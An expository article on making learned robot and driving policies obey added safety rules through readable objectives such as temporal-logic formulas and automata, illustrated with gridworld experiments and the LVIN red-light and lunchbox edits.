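# Adding safety rules to learned control policies through readable objectives

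## Policies, objectives and safety rules

A control policy is a function that chooses the next action of a robot, vehicle or other agent based on what the agent observes. In a self-driving car, it turns camera images and speed readings into steering and braking. Engineers can write such a function by hand, but for many tasks they find it easier to record a person doing the job and let an algorithm fit a policy to the recordings. The learned policy is usually stored in the weights of a neural network, which nobody can read. This makes it hard to add a safety rule later, such as a lower speed limit or a patch of floor that the robot must not cross. One proposed remedy is to learn the task in a form that people can read and edit, such as a logical formula, a diagram of task stages or program code, and then add the rule to it.

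### Rewards

Sequences of choices are usually modeled as a Markov decision process. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines this process with five components: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition model that gives the probability of each next state after an action, a reward function that assigns a number to each state and action, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" refers to the assumption that what happens next depends only on the present state and action.

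The best policy maximizes the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ shrinks the later terms. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps from now counts for about 0.35. Reinforcement learning methods look for a good policy by trial and error, without full knowledge of the transition model.

Someone still has to supply the reward function, which the textbook describes as hard because an optimiser can exploit a badly chosen reward in ways the designer never wanted. This difficulty makes demonstrations appealing.

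### Learning from demonstrations

The simplest method, behaviour cloning, fits a function that maps each recorded state to the action the expert took. Its known weakness is that small errors carry the policy into states the expert never visited, where it has no example to copy. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a slightly misaligned grasp, after which the robot's observations no longer match any demonstration. A policy with low error on the recordings can therefore still fail at the task. Engineers can reduce the problem by running the policy, asking the expert what to do in the states it reached, and retraining with those answers added to the data.

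Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain the demonstrations, then looks for a policy that maximises it. Gammelli and colleagues compare this with behavioural cloning, using the example of a robot that has to cross a city quickly. A cloned policy learns to turn right at a particular intersection, whereas an inferred reward might favour roads with high speed limits and few stop signs. That preference is useful on streets the expert never drove.

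Many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere explains any behaviour, because it makes every policy equally good. Algorithms therefore need a way to choose among reward functions, such as picking the one under which the expert outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin, or the one that requires the fewest assumptions beyond what the demonstrations show.

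A new rule is hard to add to either a cloned policy or a learned reward. *Interpretable Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) objects that cloning copies the expert without revealing the task, and that a reward from inverse reinforcement learning is still too hard to interpret for people to check or change. No single weight in a cloned network stands for "red light", so the owner can't edit the rule in and would have to record demonstrations that obey it and train again. An engineer could subtract a penalty from a learned reward, but the reward has no natural scale, so nobody can tell in advance how big the penalty must be. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) warns that summed rewards can produce wildly different behaviour depending on their relative sizes.

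### Specifications, automata and memory

A specification classifies each run as acceptable or unacceptable instead of giving it a running total. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues define a specification as a set of behaviours, where a run scores 1 if it is in the set and 0 if it is not. Joining two specifications with "and" keeps only the runs that belong to both, so the combined score is the smaller of the two scores and no weights are needed. Adding a rule can therefore only remove runs from the acceptable set, and a run that breaks the rule scores 0 however well it performs the task.

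A requirement such as "reach the goal and never touch an obstacle" has two parts. The first is that something good eventually happens. The second is a safety rule, which Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues (2025) describe as "something bad never happens" in *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints*.

To turn this into a formula one needs propositions, statements that are true or false in a given state. Here two will do, *goal* and *obstacle*. A labelling function reports which of them hold in each state. In a simulated grid it may be a lookup on a map, while on a real vehicle it is a detector working from camera images. Temporal logic then adds words for time. In the tutorial *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* by Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), the basic ones for linear temporal logic are "next" and "until", and from "until"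 come "eventually" (written F, for future) and "always" (G, for globally). With ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not", the requirement becomes:

F goal ∧ G ¬obstacle

The objective "eventually goal, and always not obstacle" requires the robot to reach the goal and never touch the obstacle. A similar objective, "not obstacle until goal", forbids contact only until the robot reaches the goal and allows it afterwards.

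The same formula translates into a diagram, or automaton, with three states. It begins in a start state and stays there while neither proposition is true. When *goal* becomes true without *obstacle*, it moves to a goal state. When *obstacle* becomes true, it moves to a trap state, whatever else is true, and no arrow leads out of the trap. An arrow also leads from the goal state to the trap, because "always" covers the time after arrival. A designer who ends the run at the goal can leave that arrow out. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) uses automata of this kind whose arrows also carry rewards, with an accepting state for success and a rejecting state for failure that cannot be undone.

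An automaton is readable, and it also gives the agent a memory. Parac and colleagues use an office laid out as a 12 by 9 grid, in which a robot earns a reward of 1 for visiting the coffee machine and then the office. When the robot is in the corridor, its position alone does not determine whether it should head for the machine or the office, so the Markov assumption fails. The assumption holds again when the state includes both the robot's square and the automaton state it has reached.

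This pairing is the product of the environment and the automaton. At each step, the robot acts and lands in a new environment state, the labelling function identifies the true propositions, and the automaton follows the matching arrow. Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues (2026) note in *Do It for HER* that standard reinforcement learning applies to the product, since the automaton state holds everything about the past that the reward depends on. For "reach the goal and never touch an obstacle" on a grid of that size, the product has 108 × 3 = 324 pairs. A planner looks for a path from the robot's square and the start state to any pair containing the goal state, without entering a pair that contains the trap. If an exhaustive search finds no such path, none exists in the model. The drawback is size. Tumova and colleagues point out that an automaton can grow exponentially with the length of its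 formula, though in practice it usually stays much smaller.

### Robustness and cost limits

A true-or-false result gives a learning algorithm little information, because a run that narrowly fails scores the same as one that fails badly. Signal temporal logic, which applies to measured quantities such as speed and distance, also has a graded score called robustness. Under the definitions in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026), the robustness of the condition "v is at most ε" is ε − v. This is the margin by which the condition holds, and it is negative when the condition fails.

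Suppose a vehicle records speeds of 3, 5 and 4.5 under the rule "always at most 4". The margins are 1, −1 and −0.5. "Always" takes the smallest margin, so the robustness of the run is −1. "Eventually at most 4" would take the largest, which is 1. A conjunction takes the minimum of its parts. If the formula also requires a distance of at least 2 metres from every obstacle, and the vehicle's closest approach is 2.3 metres, that part scores 0.3, but the whole formula still scores −1 because keeping a safe distance does not offset speeding.

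Because the score is a minimum, the algorithm may get no credit for a real improvement during training. Slowing down from 4.5 to 4 leaves the score at −1 as long as the 5 remains. Minimum and maximum functions also have sharp corners that cause problems for gradient-based methods, so researchers commonly substitute smooth approximations. Liu and colleagues train their policy to maximise expected robustness, but the average can be positive even when single runs fail. For example, scores of 1, 1 and −0.5 average 0.5, even though one run in three breaks the rule.

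Constrained reinforcement learning keeps the reward and measures safety separately. In the standard formulation, which *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) sets out, the environment returns a cost signal alongside the reward. The policy must maximise expected reward while keeping the expected total cost at or below a limit. Each kind of harm has its own cost and limit. The designer no longer has to decide how many units of task reward a collision is worth.

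The designer instead sets a limit that applies on average. Suppose touching an obstacle counts as 1 and ends the run, and the limit is 0.1 per run. A policy that hits an obstacle in one run out of ten complies. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes that a policy can stay within its limit and still take isolated unsafe actions, and proposes checking each action before the agent carries it out. A limit of zero would rule out collisions if the policy truly met it, but a finite number of trials without a collision cannot prove that it does.

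### What an added rule needs

Suppose a robot has learned the objective "reach the goal" and its owner adds the rule "never touch an obstacle". Whether the robot then avoids obstacles depends on four conditions, all of which must hold.

The formula must express what its author meant, and this is easier to get wrong than it looks. In the tutorial by Tumova and colleagues, the robot should keep off an epoxy floor, but the corresponding part of the formula is ¬G epoxy ("not always epoxy"), which a robot could satisfy by stepping off the epoxy once. The ban described in the text is G ¬epoxy ("always not epoxy"). The error is surely a misprint, but as written the formula prohibits almost nothing. Its appearance in a tutorial by specialists lends some weight to doubts about how well people can check a specification by reading it.

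Editing the formula does not change a network that is already trained, so a new rule affects behavior only if the policy depends on the formula. With a product automaton, the planner must rebuild the product and search it again. Liu and colleagues adjust the learned formula by hand and then retrain the policy on it. A policy can also take the rule as an input, if it was trained to respond to rules.

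The labelling function must be correct. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car at an intersection, which has to judge from noisy or obstructed sensors whether a pedestrian is crossing and what colour the light is. A single mistake can have lasting effects because each automaton state depends on the previous one. If the detector misses an obstacle, the automaton stays in its start state and the run counts as free of violations. If it reports an obstacle that is not there, the automaton enters the trap state and cannot leave, so the agent plans as if it had already failed.

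A robot can still make mistakes if it tracks probabilities instead of firm labels. Li and colleagues describe a mining robot that must dig up gold and carry it to a depot. One square holds worthless iron pyrite, but the robot estimates a 60% chance that it holds gold. If the robot rounds this up to "gold", it goes to the depot with nothing of value. If it keeps the probability but treats every dig in that square as an independent chance, its belief that it has gold rises from 0.6 to 0.84 after a second dig and to about 0.94 after a third, although it has learned nothing new about the square. Li and colleagues avoid this error by estimating the automaton state directly from the whole history. Parac and colleagues learn the automaton itself from noisy labels, and their policies still perform about as well as policies trained with handmade automata.

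Finally, some policy must be able to satisfy the rule from the agent's current state. If a car is travelling at 5 when the rule "always at most 4" comes into force, it has already broken the rule, and braking cannot raise the robustness of that run above −1. Whoever wrote the rule probably meant something like "within three seconds, and from then on, at most 4". A formula can also combine two reasonable requirements that cannot both be met, such as reaching a goal and avoiding an obstacle that fills the only doorway to it. Tumova and colleagues list several responses from the literature, including revising the specification, looking for the behaviour that violates it least, and giving the robot new skills. They also caution that a search can fail even when the rule can be satisfied, because the model may be too conservative or the search method incomplete.

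### Four kinds of new environment

Claims that a method "generalises" can mean different things. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024) uses a formal framework in which a change of context can affect the rewards, observations, transitions or starting states. For safety rules, it is more useful to distinguish cases by whether the layout, the rule, the task or the dynamics are new to the policy.

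In a new layout, the obstacles and goals move and everything else stays the same. A planner with a correct map can plan again, but a cloned policy has only its demonstrations. Detectors can also fail if the new place looks different from the old one. A new rule adds or changes a clause in the formula while the environment stays the same, so it is the most direct test of whether the policy depends on the formula at all. A new task changes the goal, or the order of several goals, and may keep the old safety rule. For example, a robot that fetched coffee may now have to deliver mail, still without touching an obstacle, which works only if the safety rule is separate from the first task.

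When the dynamics change, the same action can have different consequences. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) studies changes in properties such as gravity and friction under an unchanged reward. The formula for "never touch an obstacle" does not depend on friction, so it stays the same on an icy floor, but the policy must change because the robot takes longer to stop. Learned rewards are harder to transfer because many rewards can explain the same behaviour. According to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), demonstrations from one environment only partly determine the reward, and the result transfers only to dynamics that are similar enough in the relevant respects. Demonstrations under as few as two sufficiently different dynamics can remove the ambiguity, where collecting them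 is feasible.

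## A robot that must not recharge while wet

A simulated robot moves around a small grid one tile at a time, north, south, east or west. Yellow tiles recharge its battery, red tiles are lava, blue tiles are water and brown tiles dry the robot off. The robot has already learned to reach a yellow tile without touching a red one. Its owner uses five demonstrations to teach it a new rule, that it must dry off before recharging if it is wet.

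Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues used this grid in an early argument that yes-or-no specifications, unlike rewards, combine safely. In their 2017 version, the robot learns both parts of the job from the demonstrations. In the 2018 version, published at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, it is given the part about lava in advance. In both versions the new rule needs memory, as the errand to the coffee machine and the office did. One bit records whether the robot is wet, and another records whether it has ever recharged while wet.

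### Rewards and the shortcut through lava

The 2018 version shows how a learned reward can go wrong when only the layout changes. With a discount factor of 0.69, the reward keeps the robot out of the lava in the original grid, but removing one charging tile makes the best path under the same reward go through lava.

Made-up numbers reproduce the effect. Suppose recharging adds 10 and touching lava subtracts 2. A shortcut that crosses lava at step 1 and reaches a charger at step 3 has a value of 10 × 0.69³ − 2 × 0.69 = 1.91. A safe route to a charger four steps away has a value of 10 × 0.69⁴ = 2.27, so the robot takes the safe route. If that charger disappears and the nearest safe one is eight steps away, the safe route has a value of 10 × 0.69⁸ = 0.51, so the robot walks through the lava.

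In this example, raising the lava penalty above about 4 puts the robot back on the safe route. But if the robot received a reward of 10 for every step it spent on a charger, instead of once on arrival, the penalty would have to be about 13. An engineer who writes the reward by hand can set the penalty to 1,000, at least in a grid this simple. A learned reward is harder to fix because the demonstrators never touched the lava. Their routes show that lava was not worth crossing in the original grid, but give very little evidence of how bad crossing it would be if the safe charger were far away.

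Combining two learned rewards worked no better. In 2017 Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues learned one reward for recharging without touching lava and another for drying off first. They used maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, the fewest-assumptions approach, and supplied "the robot is wet" as an input, so missing memory did not cause the failures. They report that an agent following the average of the two rewards no longer avoids lava. Under the minimum of the two, a robot that gets wet has no more incentive to dry off or visit a charger. Multiplying the rewards almost works, but has faults similar to those of a single reward learned for the whole job. Under that single reward, a short-sighted agent has no reason to approach the chargers, and a far-sighted one crosses lava to reach the charger at the bottom of the grid.

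Taking the minimum fails because a reward scores each step, so the minimum can erase the incentive on every tile between a wet robot and the nearest brown tile. Specifications joined with "and" also combine by taking a minimum, but they avoid this problem because a specification scores only the whole run. A run that touches lava fails whether the safe charger is four steps away or eight. The specifications in this experiment have a time limit, so the robot must still be able to reach the distant charger before the run ends.

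### Finding the rule in five demonstrations

Five routes are consistent with many rules, most of them useless. For example, every route satisfies "always be on some tile". Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues therefore compare the demonstrations with runs of a robot that picks its moves at random. If the demonstrations satisfy a candidate rule far more often than the random runs do, the demonstrator was probably following it.

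Let n be the number of demonstrations, p the share of them that satisfy the candidate, and q the probability that a random run does. Apart from a term for prior assumptions, the score is:

n × [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))]

The part in brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If every demonstration satisfies the candidate, the score reduces to n ln(1/q). With five demonstrations, a rule that random runs always satisfy scores 0, one that they satisfy half the time scores 3.5, and one that they satisfy one time in a hundred scores 23. The method also tolerates mistakes. If one of the five demonstrations breaks the one-in-a-hundred rule, that rule still scores about 16, well above the fifty-fifty rule. A rule and its opposite get the same score, so the method must also assume that the demonstrator is usually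 competent.

Under this formula, the best-scoring rule would accept only the five demonstrated routes, making it useless on a sixth. The list of candidates prevents this, because in 2017 it contained only short formulas about tile colours and combinations of them. One of the NeurIPS reviewers of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues objected that performance therefore depends heavily on how somebody chooses the list. The later *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (2021) doesn't need a fixed list. It breaks the problem into a series of simpler ones, such as finding a small automaton that is consistent with a set of labelled example runs, and so can search an unlimited space of specifications. The preference for small automata then helps prevent overfitting to the demonstrations, as the list did before.

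Calculating q is the slow step, because an exact answer requires counting all the runs that satisfy the candidate. Knowing which rules imply which others saves much of this work. "Never touch lava or water" implies "never touch lava", so random runs cannot satisfy the stricter rule more often than the looser one. Suppose the algorithm orders such candidates from strictest to loosest and considers a stretch where all of them fit the same number of demonstrations. Along that stretch, p stays fixed and q can only rise. The score falls as q approaches p and rises again once q has passed it, so the best candidate must be at one end. The algorithm therefore calculates q only for the two ends.

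In 2018 the search covered 930 candidates with 172 calculations of q, took about 95 seconds, and found the rule about drying off. The 2017 experiment had expressed the same requirement as:

G (blue → (¬yellow W brown))

In words, whenever the robot steps on a blue tile, it must stay off yellow tiles until it has stepped on a brown one. W stands for "weak until", which, unlike the ordinary "until", does not require the robot to ever reach a brown tile. If it never does, it must stay off yellow tiles for good.

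The 2017 search got the recharging part of the task wrong. The intended task was "never touch red, and eventually reach yellow", but the top-scoring formula was "never touch red, and eventually stay on yellow forever". The intended formula came second. All five demonstrations ended with the robot parked on the yellow charger, so the stricter formula fitted them just as well and was harder to satisfy by chance. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues consider the result justified by the data, and it does no harm in this grid, since any run that satisfies the stricter formula also satisfies the intended one. But if the owner later asked the robot to recharge and then return to the office, the requirement to stay on yellow would make the combined job impossible. An owner who reads the formula might spot that requirement and delete it.

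### From the rule to the robot's behaviour

Joining the two learned formulas with "and" produces a specification for the whole job. Every run that satisfies this specification also satisfies the true task, and the robot can produce such runs. An agent that maximises the specification must therefore do the job correctly.

This reasoning is sound for a grid where some route satisfies the specification and the robot's moves have reliable results, but it is weaker as evidence about robots. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues assert that the combined specification is robust to moving the chargers. They did not test this by running a policy in each new layout and counting how often it touched lava or recharged while wet.

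A second NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues complained about this. The submitted version had no results for an agent that optimises the learned specifications, or for the agents that supposedly misbehave under the learned rewards. The reviewer asked for a test on "boat race", an environment designed to catch agents that exploit badly specified rewards. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues replied that specifications would help there. The reviewer found this convincing and raised the score, but still wanted to see the experiment. That seems right, because although the lava example is a good reason to distrust sums of learned rewards, a proof that good routes exist does not show that a particular planner or trained network will find them.

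A related weakness is that the maximum-entropy model used for scoring is accurate only when actions have predictable results. If the robot sometimes slips, the model assumes the demonstrator knew in advance when the slips would happen, which can lead to wrong conclusions about what the demonstrations show.

For a grid this small, a planner can search for a new route each time the formula changes. *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (Leahy, Mann and Serlin, 2023) aims to avoid starting over. It extends methods that learn tasks separately and then combine them with "and", "or" and "not", so that they also handle things the agent must avoid. It proves that, under some assumptions, the combined policies meet the safety requirement with no further training. This is closer to what the wet robot's owner needs, because the guarantee covers the policy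 as well as the formula.

### When no route obeys every rule

Suppose that water surrounds the last charger and the only brown tile is gone. The robot cannot recharge without getting wet, and once wet it cannot dry off, so the joined specification is unsatisfiable. Every run scores 0, whether the robot stops safely with a flat battery, recharges while wet, or wades through lava. The owner surely prefers some of these outcomes to others, but a yes-or-no objective cannot represent that preference.

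One fix is to rank the rules, with avoiding lava first, staying off the charger while wet second, and recharging last. Violating them carries penalties of 4, 2 and 1 respectively, so stopping with a flat battery is better than recharging while wet. Breaking both lower rules adds up to a penalty of only 3, so they cannot outweigh avoiding lava. An owner who would rather risk a short circuit than a flat battery can swap the last two rules, and the robot will recharge while wet but still stay out of the lava.

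This is a weighted sum again, and it works here because each rule adds either nothing or its full penalty, and no discount factor shrinks the penalties for later violations. The weights follow from the ranking, so nobody has to tune them.

Most real violations come in degrees. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) extend the same method to these in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*. In their example, a car comes up behind a broken-down vehicle and can pass only by leaving its lane. Avoiding a collision ranks above making progress, which ranks above staying in the lane. They sort violations into levels, from 0 to 1 for collision, 0 to 6 for lack of progress and 0 to 3 for leaving the lane. They multiply these levels by weights of 32, 4 and 1 and add the results. Without a collision the total is at most 27, so a collision always gives a higher total.

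| What the car does | Collision | Lack of progress | Leaving the lane | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes and returns to its lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Passes but does not return | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Gets furthest but does not return | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Stays in its lane, makes little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Collides | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

The usual robustness score is the same for the top two rows, because both cars stray equally far from the lane at their worst moment. So Halder and colleagues also count how long a violation lasts.

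Sorting violations into levels is less precise than strictly ranking exact measurements, but a strict ranking has its own problems. If one route breaks the top rule by 3.005 and another by 3.006, the first wins because of that 0.001 difference, even if it breaks the next rule by 100 and the other by only 2. A single number also cannot, in general, represent a strict ranking of continuous scores. Coarse levels, however, can reverse the intended order. A route that is slightly better on a high-ranking rule may fall into the same level as its rival and then lose on a lower-ranking rule. In 10,000 random test problems, each with eight rules in a simple one-dimensional system, Halder and colleagues found that this error shrank as they used more levels.

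They also treat deliberate rule-breaking as a last resort. The car first looks for a path that satisfies every rule and may then try to repair one that fails. If it still has no such path, it looks for the least bad violation, which a remote operator or an automatic checker should approve. If neither approves it, the car performs a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision.

### Ranking under uncertainty

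Randomness causes problems for yes-or-no objectives even when all the rules can be satisfied. Suppose the wet robot is on a slippery floor. A cautious route never touches lava but has only a 50% chance of reaching a charger in time. A bold route has a 60% chance of success and a 40% chance of ending in lava. An agent that maximises the probability of satisfying "recharge and avoid lava" picks the bold route, because joining the safety rule to the task with "and" gives the rule no priority, and a flat battery counts as the same failure as ending in lava.

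A large penalty for lava helps here, but the robot will still accept some risk of lava in return for a higher reward. Suppose one safe outcome is worth 10, another is worth 5, and lava is worth −990. The robot will then accept a risk of lava of up to 0.5% to get the 10 instead of the 5. A bigger penalty lowers the acceptable risk, but never to zero. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) generalizes this result. Its "Safety First" axiom requires that any chance of the unsafe outcome, however small, is worse than any outcome that is certainly safe. The paper shows that this preference cannot be expressed with a single reward number but can be expressed with two, if the agent first compares the probability of staying safe and uses expected reward only to break ties. Under that ordering, the slippery robot takes the cautious route.

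Another drawback of strict priority is that a robot following it would give up any amount of reward for the tiniest gain in safety. If every step carries some risk of slipping and standing still carries a little less, the robot will never leave its starting tile. Shakerinava and colleagues review a 2015 algorithm by Wray and others that allows each objective a set amount of slack. That is probably closer to what most owners want, though somebody again has to choose a number, in this case how much slack to allow.

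Owners may also be unable to rank every pair of rules. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) uses a "rulebook", a set of rules whose ranking may have gaps. One rule can outrank another, as avoiding a collision outranks using the turn signals correctly. Two rules can also be equally important or not comparable. Under such a rulebook, according to *Approximate Multi-Objective Search Under Rulebooks* (2026), a route that breaks one rule more than its rival does can be preferred only if it breaks a higher-ranked rule less. Allowing gaps spares owners from inventing a ranking, but Halder and colleagues point out that the gaps can leave the planner with several routes and no way to choose among them.

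Priorities can also depend on the situation. In *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for self-driving cars, an ambulance on duty may rank progress above rules about road structure and temporarily drive against traffic. A fixed order would be wrong here, so someone has to specify both the order and when it changes.

In these examples, people set the priority order of the rules by hand. The robot could not have learned this order from the five demonstrations that taught it to dry off, because a demonstrator who obeys every rule never reveals which one they would give up first. Comparisons between imperfect runs contain that information, and *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) tries to learn such an order from them.

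## A learned driving automaton that ran red lights

In *Learning to Plan with Logical Automata* (Araki, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2019), a simulated car crosses a 14 by 14 grid. It has to reach a goal, avoid obstacles, prefer the right-hand lane and wait at red lights until they turn green. The car learns these rules from example routes and keeps them in an automaton that a person can inspect and change. The researchers edited the rules, ran the car again and counted violations, which is the kind of experiment that the work on the wet robot lacked.

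The Logic-based Value Iteration Network (LVIN) joins the grid and the automaton into a product, learns the missing parts of that product from demonstrations, and plans over the result. After an edit, the owner only has to rerun the planner, with no retraining.

### How the car learns its table

The driving automaton has five states: ordinary driving, driving in the left lane, stopped at a red light, goal and trap. Each grid square carries at most one proposition, such as "red light" or "obstacle". A transition table gives the probability of each next state for every combination of current state and proposition. For example, ordinary driving plus a red light should lead to the red-light state with probability 1.

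Araki and colleagues generate the demonstrations with software rather than collecting them from drivers. They write the rules in temporal logic, convert them into an automaton, place obstacles and other features at random, and compute the shortest route that obeys the rules. The learner never receives the temporal logic formula. For each step of a route, it gets the car's square, the proposition that holds there, the move taken and the number of the current automaton state. A "logic oracle" supplies the state numbers, and the car needs it only during training.

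The formula for "prefer the right lane", G F ¬left ("always, eventually not in the left lane"), is looser than that description. A car can satisfy it while driving in the left lane for long stretches, as long as it always comes back. The preference comes from a lower reward in the left-lane state.

Training corrects the table by using it to predict the next state from the current state and proposition. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the table assigns to the state that came next, so a probability of 0.6 gives a penalty of 0.51 and a probability of 0.99 gives 0.01. A second penalty compares the expert's move with the one the planner recommends. Every step of the planner is differentiable, so the training algorithm can trace a wrong move back to the rewards, the movement model and the table, and adjust all of them.

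### Three updates

Value iteration is a standard way to plan in a Markov decision process. It gives each square a value, the best discounted reward obtainable from there, and improves these values by repeatedly looking one move ahead. LVIN keeps a separate map of values for each automaton state and links the maps through the transition table. Each round has three updates:

Q(s, f, a) ← R(s, f, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′, f)

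V̂(s, f) ← max over a of Q(s, f, a)

V(s, f) ← Σ TM(f′ | f, M(s)) V̂(s, f′)

Here s is a square, f is an automaton state, and a is a move. R is the reward, γ is the discount factor, P is the probability of landing on square s′, M(s) is the proposition on square s, and TM is the transition table. The first sum runs over next squares s′ and the second over next automaton states f′.

The first update scores every move and the second keeps the best score, both within a single automaton state. The third carries values from one map to another by giving each square in the current state the value of the same square in whichever state the table leads to.

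Araki and colleagues also use a kitchen task in which a robot must fetch milk and then cereal. Suppose that finishing is worth 1, γ is 0.9, and the milk is three moves from the cereal. On the "has milk" map, the milk square is worth 0.9³ = 0.73. The third update copies this value onto the milk square of the "start" map. The squares next to it are then worth 0.66, so the robot heads for the milk. The cereal square of the start map gets no value from the "has milk" map, because reaching cereal without milk leaves the robot in the start state. If the owner edits the table so that cereal comes first, the robot heads for the cereal first the next time the planner runs.

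An ordinary value iteration network, a 2016 design by Tamar and others, has no automaton, so it can't remember whether it has already visited the milk. It visited both squares in the right order in only 39% of runs, against 99.8% for LVIN, and in 34% of runs it went only to the cereal. But it did slightly better on the driving task, with 99.9% success against 99.6%, because driving has only one goal and the network's learned rewards can capture the rules of the road. The automaton's advantage in driving is therefore that people can read and change it, not that it improves performance.

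### Repairing the red-light rule

To model the effect of learning from bad drivers, Araki and colleagues built a faulty table. When the car met a red light, it entered the red-light state with probability 0.9 and the ordinary driving state with probability 0.1. Over 1,000 runs, the car ran 9.88% of red lights. They then corrected the probabilities to 1 and 0, respectively, and the car ran no red lights in 1,000 runs.

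The table's 10% chance of ignoring a red light closely matches the observed violation rate of 9.88%, which is good evidence that the table controls the car. When the automaton ignores the light, nothing makes the planner wait. With the corrected table, zero violations in 1,000 runs would still be compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 0.3%, if each run contained one red light. But the corrected table leaves no probability of ignoring a light, so any remaining violations would have to come from the planner or from a misread light, and the car never misreads a light in this grid.

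Real bad driving might not leave such an obvious error in the table. An accurate oracle would assign the red-light state to every car at a red light, including those about to drive through it. The entry that Araki and colleagues corrected would then already be 1, and the bad habit might appear in the learned moves or as transitions into the trap. Their experiment tests the repair of a fault that is already in the table, but doesn't show how often faults end up there.

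### An accurate table that changes nothing

For comparison, Araki and colleagues built a model that also learns a transition table but doesn't use it to plan. Instead, a separate neural network layer that people can't interpret carries values between the automaton states.

In the lunchbox task, the robot must pack either a sandwich or a burger, and then a banana. The control's table and LVIN's both predicted the next automaton state with 100% accuracy, but the control completed 72% of runs and LVIN 83%. A version of LVIN with the true table also completed 83%, so the learned table did not limit LVIN's performance. In the kitchen, the control completed 99.2% of runs and LVIN 99.8%.

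The difference became clear when they edited the tables. To make the robot pack the banana first, they changed the start state so that only picking up the banana, not the sandwich or burger, led to the next state. They made the opposite change at the later stage where the robot had previously fetched the banana. Of two simpler edits, one made the robot ignore the burger and the other made it ignore the sandwich.

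| Edit to the table | Measure | LVIN | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandwich only, then banana | Sandwich-to-burger ratio | 1.0 | 0.58 |
| Burger only, then banana | Burger-to-sandwich ratio | 1.0 | 0.43 |
| Banana first | Success rate | 95.0% | 1.1% |

After the last edit, the control kept trying to pack the lunchbox in the old order. It was capable of the new order, since it succeeded in 90.6% of runs when Araki and colleagues trained it on banana-first demonstrations. If the ratios for the other two edits are shares of all runs, the control chose the sandwich 58% of the time after one edit and the burger 43% of the time after the other, also about what one would expect if neither edit had any effect.

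Editing a readable part therefore helps only if that part drives behaviour, and neither reading it nor measuring its accuracy shows whether it does. An owner who had inspected the control's table would have found it perfect. An owner can find out by making an edit with an obvious effect, such as banning the burger, and checking whether the robot's behaviour changes accordingly.

LVIN itself may keep some of its rules outside the table. In another task, the agent must collect four keys and pass through four doors in an order set by the layout. The learned table for the starting state has seven entries that lead to the trap, one for each door and one for each key that the agent should not yet pick up, but none for obstacles. Yet the agent completed the task in all 1,000 runs, probably because the 2019 system also learns rewards for individual squares, which can keep the agent off obstacles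 without the table. If so, editing the obstacle entries might change very little.

Those entries are wrong because the expert never touches an obstacle. When the demonstrations contain no example of an event, training sets its entry to whatever value reduces the overall error. In another unobserved entry, the agent goes through Door B without its key and returns to the start state, when it should enter the trap. Missing examples are a particular problem for safety rules, which are mostly about events that a careful demonstrator never causes.

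### Packing a real lunchbox

Araki and colleagues tried the original lunchbox task and the three edits on a robot arm with plastic food. A motion-capture system tracked the hand and the objects and converted their positions into squares on the grid. LVIN, trained only in simulation, planned the path. The arm succeeded in 75 of 80 trials, 20 for each version of the task. In four of the five failures, the banana slipped out of the hand. In the fifth, which followed the burger-only edit, the planner produced a bad path.

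This result is encouraging for the edits. It provides less evidence about perception, because motion capture supplied nearly perfect positions and the arm had a pre-programmed grasp for each item.

### Learning without state labels

In *Deep Bayesian Nonparametric Learning of Rules and Plans from Demonstrations*, Araki, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2020) point out that their earlier method gave the learner the automaton state at every step, which nearly amounts to knowing the automaton in advance. Their new method doesn't need these labels, so it must learn the number of states as well as the contents of the table.

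The method starts by recording the order of events in each demonstration as a string, with "e" for an empty square, "a" for the first goal and "b" for the second, so one route might read "eaeb". It then builds a matrix with a row for each possible beginning of a string, a column for each ending, and the frequency of the combined string in each cell. Two beginnings that leave the automaton in the same state allow the same continuations in the same proportions, so their rows are multiples of each other. The number of independent rows therefore gives the number of states. In practice, Araki and colleagues try several numbers of states, and the error drops by a factor of ten or a hundred when they reach the right one.

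This analysis, called spectral learning, also supplies a first guess at the table. The method then tests candidate tables by planning with them and comparing the resulting moves with the expert's. The comparison can reveal rules about things the expert avoids. An obstacle never appears in the expert's sequence of events, but the expert's route shows the detour around it (Araki, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2021, *Learning and planning with logical automata*).

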